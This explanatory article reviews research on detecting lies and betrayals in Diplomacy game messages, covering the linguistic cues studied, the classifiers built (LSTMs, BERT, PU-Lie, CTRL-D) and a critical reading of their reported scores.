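Players may miss lies because the wording contains no clues, or because they overlook the clues that are there. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) compared how allies talked in friendships that ended in betrayal and in friendships that lasted. Peskov and colleagues later examined individual messages for words that were more common in lies. Both studies found differences, but they were too small for a player to rely on when judging a particular message.

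### How to find a betrayal without labels

Niculae and colleagues collected 145,000 messages from 249 finished games on two websites. They used the players' orders to work out who was on good terms with whom. Supporting another player's unit counted as a friendly act, while invading another player's territory or supporting their enemy counted as a hostile one. They ignored ambiguous moves, such as two players trying to enter the same empty province, because allies sometimes do this to keep the province empty.

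Two players counted as friends if they had exchanged at least two consecutive acts of support over at least three seasons, with no more than five seasons between one act and the next. If the friendship then ended in at least two attacks, it counted as a betrayal, and whoever attacked first was the betrayer. By these definitions, there were 250 betrayals.

Friendships become more stable with age. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending in hostility, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten or more. The researchers matched each betrayal with an unbroken friendship of about the same length, at about the same point in a game, so that differences in wording would not just reflect the friendship's age.

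These 500 friendships make up the betrayal corpus, described in Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016), *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset*. To protect the players' privacy, the public version contains measurements of each message and shuffled lists of its words instead of the text, so other researchers can't label the lies in it.

Under this definition of a betrayer, a player who sees an attack coming and strikes first counts as the betrayer, even if the other player had been lying for several turns. The researchers used only messages from before the last act of support, because they wanted to study people who still appeared to be cooperating. They would have left out Austria's false promise in the invented turn from the first section, because Austria makes it in the same turn as its attack.

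### How allies talked before a betrayal

Niculae and colleagues used software to classify sentences as positive, negative or neutral and to score messages for politeness. They counted requests, messages, sentences and words. They also counted words from several lists, including planning words such as "next" and "thereafter", claim markers such as "I believe", and premise markers such as "because".

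For each measure, they calculated the imbalance between the two allies, which is the betrayer's score minus the victim's. The p-values below give the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if betrayers and victims did not really differ.

| Measure | Friendships that ended in betrayal | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | The betrayer was more positive | 0.008 |
| Planning words | The victim used more | 0.03 |
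| Politeness | The victim was slightly less polite | 0.09 |
| Number of messages | One ally sent more than the other | Below 0.001 |

In one example, Germany proposes a long joint campaign to Austria. Austria replies "Sounds like a perfect plan!", thanks Germany warmly, and invades German territory immediately afterwards.

The politeness gap is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The planning gap is, but the researchers tested about 16 measures, and we would expect roughly one to be significant by chance. The result for positive sentiment has better support, because betrayers were also more positive than comparable players in lasting friendships (p = 0.001).

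Niculae and colleagues conclude that lasting friendships are balanced, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. A lasting friendship has no betrayer or victim, so they assigned the roles arbitrarily. Even if one friend in each pair is much more polite than the other, the difference will be positive in some pairs and negative in others, and the average will be close to zero. The size of the gap in each pair, ignoring its direction, would be a better test.

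We also don't know why the differences arise. Niculae and colleagues speculate that betrayers are so positive because they are overcompensating for what they are about to do. Victims might plan more because only they expect the alliance to continue. But Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal* suggests that a victim's constant planning may have seemed bossy and helped to drive the ally away. In that case, the betrayer might not have been hiding anything when the victim wrote those messages.

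### What 57% accuracy means

To test whether these measures could predict a betrayal, Niculae and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal from 712 seasons from friendships that lasted. On games left out of its training data, it classified 57% of seasons correctly.

Always answering "lasting friendship" would be right for 712 of the 1,375 seasons, or 52%. The classifier got about 70 more seasons right. The improvement is statistically significant, but it amounts to about five seasons in every hundred.

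The classifier correctly labelled 57% of an almost even mix of betrayals and lasting friendships. Science News reported that it could "peg future betrayal 57 percent of the time", which sounds as if it caught 57% of betrayals.

Niculae and colleagues say the classifier did better than the victims, who failed to see the betrayals coming. But the victims had to fail, because the researchers only included friendships in which both players were still supporting each other. Players who became suspicious early enough to end an alliance would not appear as victims. The comparison shows that the messages contained some information the victims hadn't acted on, but it doesn't measure how well Diplomacy players predict betrayals in general.

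The researchers also tried to predict when a betrayal would happen. They trained a classifier only on friendships that had lasted at least four seasons and ended in betrayal, to pick out the season just before the last act of support. Such seasons made up 14% of the total, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.31. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25.

The cues changed as the betrayal approached. Over the whole friendship, betrayers were, if anything, more polite than their victims, but just before the end they became less polite and the victims became more so. Betrayers also became more positive, and victims made more requests. According to the researchers' overview, *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!*, the two allies did not seem to differ at all when the betrayal was four or more seasons away. To use politeness as a warning sign, a player would therefore already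 need to know roughly how close the betrayal was.

The classifier judged a whole season of conversation between two players, and the label came from what they did later, so its results don't show whether a particular message is a lie. A player may have meant every word at the time and still betrayed the other later, or told several lies without ever betraying them.

### Which words were more common in lies?

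The 2020 corpus allows a more direct test because its senders labelled each message. Peskov and colleagues trained one classifier on the individual words in the messages and another on eight word lists they call Harbingers, adapted from the 2015 study. They looked at which words and lists predicted a lie.

| Pointed towards a lie | Pointed towards the truth |
|---|---|
| Sincerity: "sincerely", "frankly" | Casual address: "dude", "man" |
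| Apology: "accusation", "fallout", "alternatives" | Shared information: "fyi", "useful", "information" |
| Contested places: Budapest, Sevastopol | Times: "weekend", "morning" |
| Subjective words and premises | A more secure place: Berlin |
| | Expansion words: "later", "additionally" |

The words about sincerity are the easiest to understand, since someone telling the truth has less need to insist on it. In one message, which Italy marked as a lie and Germany believed, Italy writes, "If I were lying to you, I'd smile and say 'that sounds great.'" Italy then claims to be honest and to have sincerely thought of the two of them as partners.

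Many of the other words probably reflect a message's topic more than whether its author is lying. People who mention the weekend are often explaining when they can reply, which they seldom have a reason to lie about. Budapest comes up when players are competing for it, which is when a false promise is most useful. These words could still help a detector, but they would not help it much to tell an honest promise about Budapest from a dishonest one.

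The word lists are also cruder than their names suggest. The list for premises includes "for" and "as", which appear in all sorts of sentences. The list for subjectivity includes "able", "accept" and "actually". "Besides", "furthermore" and "moreover" are on both the premise and expansion lists, even though premises were associated with lies and expansion words with truth.

The two Diplomacy studies only partly agree about these lists. Expansion words were a sign of good faith in both, and future betrayers in the 2015 study used fewer of them. But Niculae and colleagues found no significant difference in subjective language between betrayals and lasting friendships, whereas Peskov and colleagues found more of it in lies. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because betraying an ally is different from lying in a message.

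### How much can a word's weight tell us?

Peskov and colleagues found the individual words using logistic regression, a method that gives each word a weight, or coefficient, and adds up the weights to estimate how likely a message is to be a lie:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability of a lie, each x is the number of times a particular word appears, and each b is that word's coefficient. If the rest of the message stays the same, each additional use of a word multiplies the estimated odds of a lie by e to the power of b. A positive coefficient therefore raises the estimate, and a coefficient of about 0.69 doubles the odds.

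Doubling the odds sounds like a lot, but most messages are honest to begin with. Suppose that a message has a 5% chance of being a lie, which is odds of 1 to 19. If it contains "sincerely" and this doubles the odds to 2 to 19, the chance of a lie rises only to about 9.5%. A player would still be right to believe the message more than nine times out of ten. (The doubling is invented, because Peskov and colleagues report which way the words pointed but not how large the coefficients were.)

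Chance can easily produce a positive coefficient in a corpus of this size. The training games contain only 591 lies, and most words appear in few of them. A word that has nothing to do with lying and appears in 20 training messages should turn up in about one lie, but about 6% of the time it will turn up in three or more, at least three times as many as expected. Among 1,000 such words, about 60 would look like clues to deception.

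A word can also reflect one person's habits. If the player who said "dude" most often was honest, the classifier would learn to associate "dude" with honesty. This could affect several of the words in the table, because there were only nine training games and a few players told many of the lies. The groups of words are more convincing than the individual words, but they are the researchers' interpretation. For example, "alternatives" doesn't obviously belong with the words of apology.

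### Do lies look the way players expect?

Peskov and colleagues asked players what a lie looks like, and the players mentioned evasiveness, shorter messages, too many qualifications and invented hypothetical scenarios. They seem to have been wrong about length. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) compared linguistic features across 14 collections of truthful and deceptive texts, including the 2020 corpus. Of the 18 features it lists, word count was the most strongly related to lying in Diplomacy, and longer messages were more likely to be lies.

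The correlation between message length and lying was 0.10, which is low partly because lies are rare. When about 5% of messages are lies, a correlation of this size means that lies are on average nearly half a standard deviation longer than other messages. This difference is noticeable, but a few very long messages could account for much of it.

The labelling rules may also partly explain why lies were longer, since one deceptive part made the whole message a lie and a long message has more parts. Length could also help explain why subjective words and premises were more common in lies, since a longer message is more likely to contain words from any list.

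Velutharambath and Klinger found no cue that worked consistently across the 14 collections. In several collections of reviews and opinions, longer texts were more likely to be truthful. Liars used the word "I" more in 8 of the collections, although psychologists have often argued that liars avoid it to distance themselves from what they say. In Diplomacy, liars also used it more, but the correlation was only 0.05.

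Research outside Diplomacy also suggests that most verbal cues are weak. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 verbal and nonverbal cues. Liars gave less information and told less convincing stories, but many of the cues had little or no connection with lying. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) used 44 studies to examine 79 cues that computers can count. The average effect was small and depended on the situation. Truth-tellers used slightly more words expressing uncertainty, so the Diplomacy players' suspicion of hedging may also be misplaced.

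Even these small effects may be overestimates. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Timothy Luke used simulations to show that publication bias and small samples could have greatly inflated the reported effects. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* summarises his finding that, with only a slight bias towards publishing positive results, the existing evidence looks much as it would if people could not use any cue to spot a lie.

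*Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* disputes this negative view, arguing that reviews based on the 2003 data neglect dozens of later studies of what people say, as opposed to how they behave. When experts score statements on a set of criteria, such as how much detail they give about time and place, truthful statements score higher than false ones. In *Verbal Lie Detection*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) report a difference between the two of about half a standard deviation for adults.

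But researchers have mostly tested these criteria on accounts of past events, where an honest speaker can draw on memories and a liar has to invent something. A Diplomacy player who promises to support an attack next turn has no memory of the event to draw on, whether the promise is honest or not. The criteria might help detect lies about what another player said, but there is less reason to expect them to work for promises.

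*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that removed many of the differences in topic that might help a classifier. Participants argued for a given statement, and an argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. The usual cues had no significant relationship with deception, and classifiers that did well on other collections performed close to chance. The researchers suspect that many earlier successes came from how the data was collected. Their participants were following instructions and had little to gain by deceiving anyone, so Diplomacy players might still leave more traces of their lies.

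### Could liars avoid the cues?

A player who reads that liars say "sincerely" can stop saying it. Niculae and colleagues make a similar point about betrayal, which would hardly ever succeed if players had a reliable way to see it coming. An obvious and reliable cue therefore probably wouldn't survive among experienced players. Weak cues could still exist, because players wouldn't notice them in a single game even if they show up across hundreds of friendships.

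Avoiding a cue can also make a lie less effective. Liars may profess their sincerity because it works, just as long apologies seemed to in the 2020 games. Some words are also hard to avoid. A player who wants to lure an ally into a false attack has to say where the attack will be and offer support. The word "support" appears in half of the lies that both the receivers and Peskov and colleagues' best classifier caught, but there were only ten such lies.

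Neither group of researchers tested whether players write differently after being told about the cues. Such a test would show which cues work only when liars don't know about them. Honest players might also change their wording to avoid sounding like liars.

Liars may not need to study the cues to avoid them, because a short, plain message contains few. The receiver and the best classifier both missed 137 of the 207 lies in the test games. Peskov and colleagues describe many of the believed messages as tame, and give the example "idk if it's true just letting u know since were allies". They suggest that keeping a lie brief and to the point may be the best way to avoid detection.

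This fits with the finding that lies are longer on average, since a classifier that learns this pattern will be more likely to label short messages truthful, including short lies. Liars in interview studies also try to keep their stories simple, according to Vrij and colleagues, but there the missing detail can give them away, whereas a brief answer is not unusual in Diplomacy. Peskov and colleagues do not report how often players caught lies of different lengths, so their advice to liars rests mainly on examples.

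## How are classifiers trained to flag lies, and how far do they get?

A single word is weak evidence of whether a message is a lie, but a classifier can combine many such clues. Peskov and colleagues trained several classifiers on nine games from the 2020 corpus, with 591 lies and 12,541 truthful messages. The one they call their best caught 38 of the 207 lies in the two test games, four fewer than the players did. Some of the others seem to have caught more than half of the lies, but only by flagging a quarter or more of all the messages.

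### Making errors on lies cost more

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training messages. Because lies are rare in Diplomacy, a classifier can get a low loss by calling almost everything truthful if every message counts equally. This happened when Velutharambath and Klinger trained RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the 2020 corpus. They used the same default settings for all 14 of their collections and did not adjust for the rarity of lies in Diplomacy. The model was 95% accurate but had a lie F1 of zero.

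Peskov and colleagues made errors on lies cost more than errors on truthful messages. The usual way to do this is to multiply the loss on each lie by a penalty w:

loss = −w × y × log(p) − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for a lie and 0 for a truthful message, and p is the classifier's estimated probability that the message is a lie. Setting w to about 21 would give the 591 lies in the training games the same total weight as the 12,541 truthful messages.

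A higher penalty mostly makes a classifier quicker to flag messages. Suppose the words of a message really do imply a probability q that it is a lie. A classifier trained with penalty w, and set to flag anything it scores above one half, should flag the message when

q > 1 ÷ (1 + w).

Without an extra penalty for missed lies (w = 1), the classifier flags a message only if it is more likely a lie than not, and very few are. With w = 19, a 5% chance of a lie is enough. A player deciding whether to doubt an ally faces the same trade-off, where w is how many times worse it is to believe a lie than to doubt the truth.

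Peskov and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best F1 on the validation game. That game contains at most 89 lies, because the training games contain 591 and the test games at least 207, out of a total of 887 by Velutharambath and Klinger's count. Wongkamjan and colleagues count 45 fewer in total. A few messages could therefore have changed the penalty considerably, which may be why some of the models flag far more messages than others.

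Researchers can also choose training messages in which lies are more common. For their detector in *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues started with 344 messages, 59 of them lies (about 17%), for which experts had written out the logical form of the negotiation. They then added 1,500 other messages and extracted the logical forms automatically.

### From word lists to whole conversations

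The simplest of the 2020 models is a logistic regression on the eight Harbingers word lists, which cover claims, subjectivity, premises, contingency, comparisons, expansion and two kinds of words about time. It has very few weights to learn, so it can't memorise particular players' habits, but it ignores any word that isn't on a list.

The bag-of-words model is also a logistic regression, but it has a separate weight for every word. It can learn from place names and slang but not from word order, so it represents "I will attack Russia, not you" and "I will attack you, not Russia" identically.

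A long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes word order into account by processing a message one word at a time and updating a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Learned "gates" control how much of the old memory remains and how much of the new word goes in. After the last word, the network uses the memory to estimate the probability that the message is a lie.

All three of these models treat each message in isolation. The hierarchical LSTM, which Peskov and colleagues call the Context LSTM, first turns each message into a list of numbers, then runs an LSTM over those lists in the order the players sent the messages. Its estimate for a message can therefore depend on everything the two players have already written to each other, but not on anything they write later. The receiver is in a similar position, but also knows what other players have been saying.

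In one conversation, France tells Austria, "I am worried about a steamroller Russia Turkey alliance". This was a lie, but Austria believed it and the single-message LSTM classified it as truthful. The Context LSTM correctly labeled it a lie, apparently because the preceding message was a question about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating.

Peskov and colleagues also tried adding BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text to fill in missing words. BERT represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so a classifier using it doesn't have to learn English from 13,132 messages. The researchers fine-tuned these embeddings, adjusting them further while training on Diplomacy. Finally, they gave some models the power difference between the two players.

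### How well did the models do?

The two F1 scores depend only on how many lies a model catches and how many honest messages it wrongly flags, so both numbers can be worked out from the scores. In this table the scores are from Peskov and colleagues, and most of the counts are estimates made in this way. (The counts of 38 and 42 lies are published.)

| Model | Macro F1 | Lie F1 | Lies caught, of 207 | Honest messages flagged, of 2,268 |
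|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "truth" | 47.8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 39.8 | 14.9 | 108 | 1,140 |
| Word lists | 52.8 | 24.6 | 123 | 670 |
| Bag of words | 54.3 | 19.1 | 54 | 310 |
| LSTM | 53.8 | 13.7 | 22 | 100 |
| Context LSTM | 55.8 | 19.2 | 41 | 180 |
| Context LSTM + BERT | 52.7 | 13.5 | 29 | 190 |
| Context LSTM + power | 57.2 | 20.9 | 38 | 120 |
| Context LSTM + power + BERT | 56.1 | 27.0 | 113 | 510 |
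| Players | 58.1 | 22.5 | 42 | 120 |

(A chart in Peskov's dissertation, *Gathering Language Data Using Experts* (2022), repeats many of these scores but seems to attach some of them to the wrong models. It gives the players a macro F1 of 52.7, for example, which belongs to the Context LSTM with BERT.)

The models' ranking depends on the score. The Context LSTM with power has the highest macro F1 of any model, and Peskov and colleagues describe it as nearly as good as the players. The same model with BERT added has the highest lie F1, followed by the simple word lists, and both beat the players on that score.

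The disagreement comes from how many messages each detector flags. The word lists caught about 59% of the lies by flagging an estimated 790 messages, almost a third of the total, and only about 16% of those were lies. The Context LSTM with power flagged an estimated 157 messages, of which 24% were lies, and missed more than four lies in five. The LSTM scores higher on macro F1 because the word lists wrongly flag hundreds of honest messages, which lowers their truth F1.

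The classifiers miss most lies when they flag about as many messages as the players do, but the model with power and BERT, which flagged a quarter of all messages, caught about 55% of the lies with a precision of about 18%. A player who would rather have many false alarms than be deceived could use it. On average, acting on its flags would be worthwhile if believing a lie did at least four and a half times as much harm as doubting an honest ally. But allies might notice that the player was doubting so many messages.

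Access to earlier messages seems to help classifiers detect lies. The Context LSTM caught nearly twice as many lies as the plain LSTM, and about 19% of the messages each model flagged were lies. If the Context LSTM had merely flagged more messages, its precision would normally have fallen.

It is less clear whether BERT helps. Adding it to the Context LSTM lowered both macro F1 and lie F1. Adding it to the version with power lowered macro F1 slightly and raised lie F1 by six points, mostly because the model flagged about four times as many messages. Peskov and colleagues conclude that BERT made no notable improvement and suggest that they had too little training data for it.

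Several of these differences could also be due to chance. The test games contain only 207 lies, so even if every message were independent, chance could easily move a model's macro F1 by two or three points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because messages from the same liar in the same game are related.

### Which lies did the best model catch?

Peskov and colleagues compared the players' judgments of each message with the predictions of the Context LSTM with power. Both were right about 2,055 of the 2,475 messages, but nearly all of those messages were honest. On the 207 lies, they were usually both wrong.

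| Who caught the lie | Lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and player | 10 | A hesitant offer: "I might be able to support you to Munich" |
| Model only | 28 | "Sorry for the stab earlier", followed by a plan to stop France together and share a draw |
| Player only | 32 | A denial of something Turkey had reported, with the suggestion that Turkey was stirring up trouble |
| Neither | 137 | A plan to attack England in 1901, with a request for support |

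The model flagged some of the excuses and grand promises that fooled players, but it could not check a claim with someone else. Neither the model nor the players flagged any message containing the word "true" as a lie.

The word "support" appears in five of the ten lies that both caught but is rare in the other three groups. Peskov and colleagues take this as a sign that lies are easier to catch when the liar gets into specifics. The evidence is thin, because the group that neither caught is so large that "support" could also appear in five of its messages and still be in only 4% of them. The example from that group also contains the word.

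The overlap between the model and the players is more informative. If the two had caught lies independently of each other, we would expect them to share about eight:

42 × 38 ÷ 207 ≈ 7.7

Between them, the players and the model caught 70 of the 207 lies (34%), but both caught only ten of the same lies. Whether a player caught a lie is therefore a poor guide to whether the model did, and a player and a model together could find many more lies than either could alone.

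They also made mostly different mistakes on honest messages. Only about 20 honest messages were flagged by both, so doubting every message that either one flagged would mean doubting about 223 honest ones. This rule would have a precision of about 24%, the same as the model's, and a lie F1 of 28, higher than any score in the table. Peskov and colleagues suggest that their models could help people decide in the moment whether someone is deceiving them. These counts support the idea, although nobody in the study played with a model's advice, and players with that advice might have doubted different messages.

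The claim that the model is nearly as good as the players holds up reasonably well on these two games. The model caught 28 lies that the players missed, and the players caught 32 that the model missed, a difference well within the range of chance. The best 2020 model outscored the players on the 915 messages used in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), which were all to or from the winner of one of the test games. Its lie F1 was 31.8, compared with 24.7 for the players, and its macro F1 was 60.7, compared with 55.6. The same model's lie F1 was about 11 points lower on the full test set.

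### Can a model predict which messages players will doubt?

Peskov and colleagues also trained the same models to predict suspected lies, using the receivers' labels instead of the senders'. A model that predicted these labels well would show what makes people suspicious, whether or not their suspicions were right. There are no human scores for comparison, because nobody asked players to guess which messages someone else would doubt.

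| Model | Macro F1 | F1 for suspected lies |
|---|---|---|
| Always "believed" | 48.3 | none |
| Random | 38.3 | 11.8 |
| Word lists | 45.9 | 14.7 |
| Bag of words | 51.5 | 13.7 |
| LSTM | 53.8 | 13.6 |
| Context LSTM | 54.3 | 15.0 |
| Context LSTM + BERT | 53.3 | 15.1 |
| Context LSTM + power | 53.3 | 13.0 |
| Context LSTM + power + BERT | 53.6 | 12.4 |

The models predict poorly which messages receivers will suspect are lies. Receivers suspected about 166 of the test messages, so a model that marked every message as suspected would score about 12.6. The best model in the table scores 15.1, and the model that did best on actual lies by the same measure scores slightly less than 12.6.

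One explanation is that suspicion depends on things outside the conversation, such as a warning from another player or a unit that moved to the wrong place last turn. Receivers also differ in how readily they doubt people, and a model trained on other games has no information about how trusting a particular player is. Some labels are odd, like Italy's label for Germany's joke about brewing lagers. The senders' labels have problems too, but each sender knew what they intended.

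### PU-Lie and positive-unlabelled learning

*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the shortage of lies. It reports a macro F1 of 0.60 on the 2020 corpus, higher than any of the 2020 models and slightly higher than the players' 0.581.

Their model uses BERT with its parameters frozen during training. A small network processes hand-made features, including pronouns, hedging, assertiveness, sentiment, the season and the power difference. The model joins this network's output to BERT's representation of the message, and a final layer turns the combination into a single score.

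Training PU-Lie adjusts only 1,345 parameters, compared with about 1.2 to 2.3 million for the LSTM models that Kuwar and colleagues tested. More than half of these must be in PU-Lie's final layer, which needs a weight for each of the 768 numbers that BERT produces. Training took less than two minutes, compared with 18 to 28 minutes for the LSTM models. But using PU-Lie still requires running all of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters.

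The "PU" stands for positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data in which some positive cases are known and everything else is unlabelled. In fraud detection, for instance, a bank may know about some fraudulent payments but can't treat the rest as reliable examples of honest ones, because some of them may also be fraudulent.

The method corrects for this with an estimate, π, of the share of positive cases in the unlabelled data. Kuwar and colleagues set π to 0.05. They describe their loss in words, and the standard formula for a loss of this kind is

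R = π × E_P[loss if a lie] + E_U[loss if truthful] − π × E_P[loss if truthful]

E_P is the average over the known lies, and E_U is the average over the unlabelled messages. "Loss if truthful" is the loss the model's score would incur if the message were truthful. The middle term treats every unlabelled message as truthful, which wrongly penalises the model for giving high scores to the lies hidden among them. The last term estimates this wrongful penalty from the known lies and subtracts it.

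Suppose treating unlabelled messages as truthful gives an average loss of 0.30, and treating known lies as truthful gives an average loss of 2.0. If 5% of the unlabelled messages are lies, they contribute 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10 of the 0.30, and the honest messages contribute the remaining 0.20.

In the 2020 corpus, however, senders marked every message as truthful or deceptive, so researchers have more than 16,400 messages labelled as truthful. Kuwar and colleagues list "no annotation" as a possible value for both the sender's and the receiver's label, but according to the University of Maryland's data page, only the receiver's label can be missing.

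The effect of the loss then depends on which messages Kuwar and colleagues treated as unlabelled, which they don't specify. If they used the whole training set, including the lies, about 5% of the messages really are lies and the correction is right. But in that case the formula gives almost exactly the ordinary loss, which they could have calculated directly from the labels.

If PU-Lie used only the messages marked as truthful as its unlabelled data, its formula subtracts an error that is mostly absent, which pushes the scores of known lies up harder than ordinary training would. With the usual logistic loss, however, a model that perfectly minimised either the PU-Lie formula or the ordinary one would rank the messages in the same order of suspicion, and would flag the same ones once the cut-off was adjusted. A model as small as PU-Lie won't minimise the loss perfectly, so the method might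 still make some difference.

A better argument for positive-unlabelled learning here is that hurried players may have marked some lies as truthful, but are less likely to have accidentally marked honest messages as lies. In that case π should be the share of lies among the messages marked as truthful, which is unknown for the 2020 corpus. In the human–Cicero corpus, experts found 13 lies among the roughly 1,500 messages that players had not marked as lies, or less than 1%. If the 2020 players were about as careful, a π of 5% would be much too high.

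Kuwar and colleagues also describe the labels the wrong way round, with "true" meaning a lie. In the data, "true" means truthful, as stated on the Hugging Face dataset card. This is probably just a slip in the description, since they correctly treat lies as the rare class elsewhere.

### How much better is a macro F1 of 0.60?

Kuwar and colleagues compared PU-Lie with six other models they trained themselves, and the closest scored 0.547. But some of the six did much worse than similar models had in 2020. Their logistic regression on words scored 0.39, compared with 0.543 for the 2020 bag-of-words model and the 0.478 that Peskov and colleagues got by always answering "truth". Kuwar and colleagues' LSTM with BERT and power scored 0.49, compared with 0.561 for its 2020 counterpart. PU-Lie leads the best published model from 2020 by about three points.

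Even that lead may have little to do with positive-unlabelled learning. PU-Lie is the only model for which Kuwar and colleagues describe tuning the cut-off for flagging a message, and the 2020 results show how much scores can change with the number of messages a model flags. Kuwar and colleagues also don't say how they split the games between training and testing, or which messages they used to choose the cut-off. If they used the test messages, the score would be too high. Training the same network with an ordinary weighted loss, and tuning its cut-off the same way, would show whether the new loss helps.

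Kuwar and colleagues argue that catching lies matters more than recognising honest messages, yet they report only macro F1, which gives the two equal weight. We can still work out roughly what lie F1 to expect. If they used the same 2,475 test messages as Peskov and colleagues, all of these results would give a macro F1 of 0.60:

| Lies caught, of 207 | Honest messages flagged | Precision | Lie F1 |
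|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (14%) | 0 | 100% | 0.24 |
| 41 (20%) | about 80 | 35% | 0.25 |
| 104 (50%) | about 360 | 22% | 0.31 |
| 207 (100%) | about 680 | 23% | 0.38 |

The top and bottom rows are unrealistic, because no model tested on this corpus has come close to perfect precision or recall. A lie F1 between about 0.25 and 0.31 is more plausible. That would be better than the players' 0.225, but the 2020 model with power and BERT had already reached 0.27.

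## Does knowing the state of the board help?

A Diplomacy player can look at the board before deciding whether to believe a promise. If Austria offers Turkey support while two Austrian armies stand next to Bulgaria, Turkey can see what Austria might gain by breaking its word. The only information about the board that Peskov and colleagues gave their 2020 classifiers was the power difference, which slightly improved most of the classifiers' scores.

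*Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, presents CTRL-D, a detector that uses Cicero to estimate what each player could gain or lose from a proposal. In its main test, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed another 61 lies. The published results don't show how much of its success comes from the board and how much from the text.

### Power difference

The power difference is the sender's number of supply centres minus the receiver's. If Italy has seven and Germany has two, the power difference is 5 for Italy's messages to Germany and −5 for Germany's replies. Peskov and colleagues included it because a stronger player may feel freer to lie to a neighbour.

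They trained four of their models with and without this number. Each table cell gives the figure without it first, then the figure with it. Most of the counts are again estimated from the scores.

| Model | Macro F1 | Lie F1 | Lies caught, of 207 | Honest messages flagged, of 2,268 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 52.8 → 52.9 | 24.6 → 23.7 | 123 → 111 | 670 → 620 |
| Bag of words | 54.3 → 54.9 | 19.1 → 20.2 | 54 → 58 | 310 → 310 |
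| Context LSTM | 55.8 → 57.2 | 19.2 → 20.9 | 41 → 38 | 180 → 120 |
| Context LSTM + BERT | 52.7 → 56.1 | 13.5 → 27.0 | 29 → 113 | 190 → 510 |

Macro F1 went up in all four comparisons, but the two simpler models hardly changed, and the word lists did slightly worse on lie F1. The Context LSTM caught about as many lies as before and wrongly flagged about a third fewer honest messages. Its gain of 1.4 points in macro F1 could be due to chance, since there were only two test games, but the improvement would be useful if it were reliable.

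The model with BERT improved the most. With the power difference, it flagged almost three times as many messages, and its precision still rose from about 13% to 18%. But without the power difference, its lie F1 was below the 14.9 achieved by random guessing, so part of the gain may only be recovery from a bad training run. Peskov and colleagues report one score per model, so readers can't tell how much a model's score would vary between training runs.

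The power difference was no more useful for predicting which messages receivers would suspect. Adding it raised F1 for suspected lies by less than a point for the word lists and the bag of words, and lowered it by two to three points for the two neural models.

Peskov and colleagues don't report whether stronger players lied more. Their logistic regressions must have produced a coefficient for the power difference, and its sign would have been a simple test of whether strength encourages lying.

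### What a score difference leaves out

In the first year of a game, the power difference does not indicate who is winning. Russia starts with four supply centres and everyone else with three, and no centre changes hands until the end of the Fall turn. Throughout 1901, the difference is therefore 1 for messages from Russia, −1 for messages to Russia, and 0 for all others. A classifier could use it to recognise Russia but not a strong player.

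Power difference can relate only loosely to lying, as the conversation on the University of Maryland's data page shows. Russia's two lies to Turkey come in Spring 1901, when the power difference is 1. When Russia apologises for the stab in Fall 1905, the difference is 7, and Russia marks the apology as truthful.

The power difference also doesn't reflect geography or where the armies are. A seven-centre England and a seven-centre Russia have the same power difference with a two-centre Turkey, although Russia borders Turkey and England starts on the other side of the map. In the invented turn from the first section, Austria takes Bulgaria with an army from Serbia and support from Greece. If the supporting army had been in Vienna instead, the attack would have failed at one against one, but the power difference would have been the same.

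Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2024 study of Cicero points out that a betrayer often sets up the tactical conditions for a betrayal while using messages to hide the goal. Detecting this requires knowing which units can reach which provinces and what the message asks the recipient to do with their own units.

### Game features in PU-Lie

Kuwar and colleagues also tested information about the game, in the models that they compared with PU-Lie. Four of these combined BERT with an LSTM:

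| Additions to BERT and the LSTM | Macro F1 | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Game features | 0.547 | 25 |
| Game features and linguistic features | 0.545 | 25 |
| Extra copies of the lies | 0.510 | 10 |
| Power embeddings | 0.490 | 10 |

Kuwar and colleagues conclude that game features are valuable and that the power embeddings, which they say reflect "strategic dominance or control", may be noisy or redundant. The gap between 0.547 and 0.490 is much larger than the variation of about 0.01 they found between training runs. But the two models with game features were also trained for two and a half times as many passes through the data, which could explain some or all of the gap.

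None of the four is the same network with only the game information removed. The closest is the one trained on extra copies of the lies, which may have raised or lowered its score, so the comparison can't show how much the game features added.

It also can't show that relative strength is useless, because the game features include the score difference along with the season and the players' countries. The countries could mislead a classifier. If an especially dishonest player happened to play Italy in the training games, a model could learn to associate Italy with lying, which wouldn't help in a game where an honest player has Italy. PU-Lie uses the same kinds of features, and Kuwar and colleagues don't report a version without them.

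### How CTRL-D reads a proposal

CTRL-D stands for "CounTerfactual RL against Deception". RL is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training through which Cicero learned to evaluate positions. The detector looks for proposals in which one player asks another to give particular orders, and estimates what would happen if each player did or didn't follow the plan.

The method first turns the message into a logical form. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to "support hold". A parser converts this into Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph that records who does what to whom. Here the graph contains a proposal from Austria, a supporting action by Italy, and a unit that holds in Serbia. A program then rewrites the graph as a game order for Italy to support Austria's unit in Serbia.

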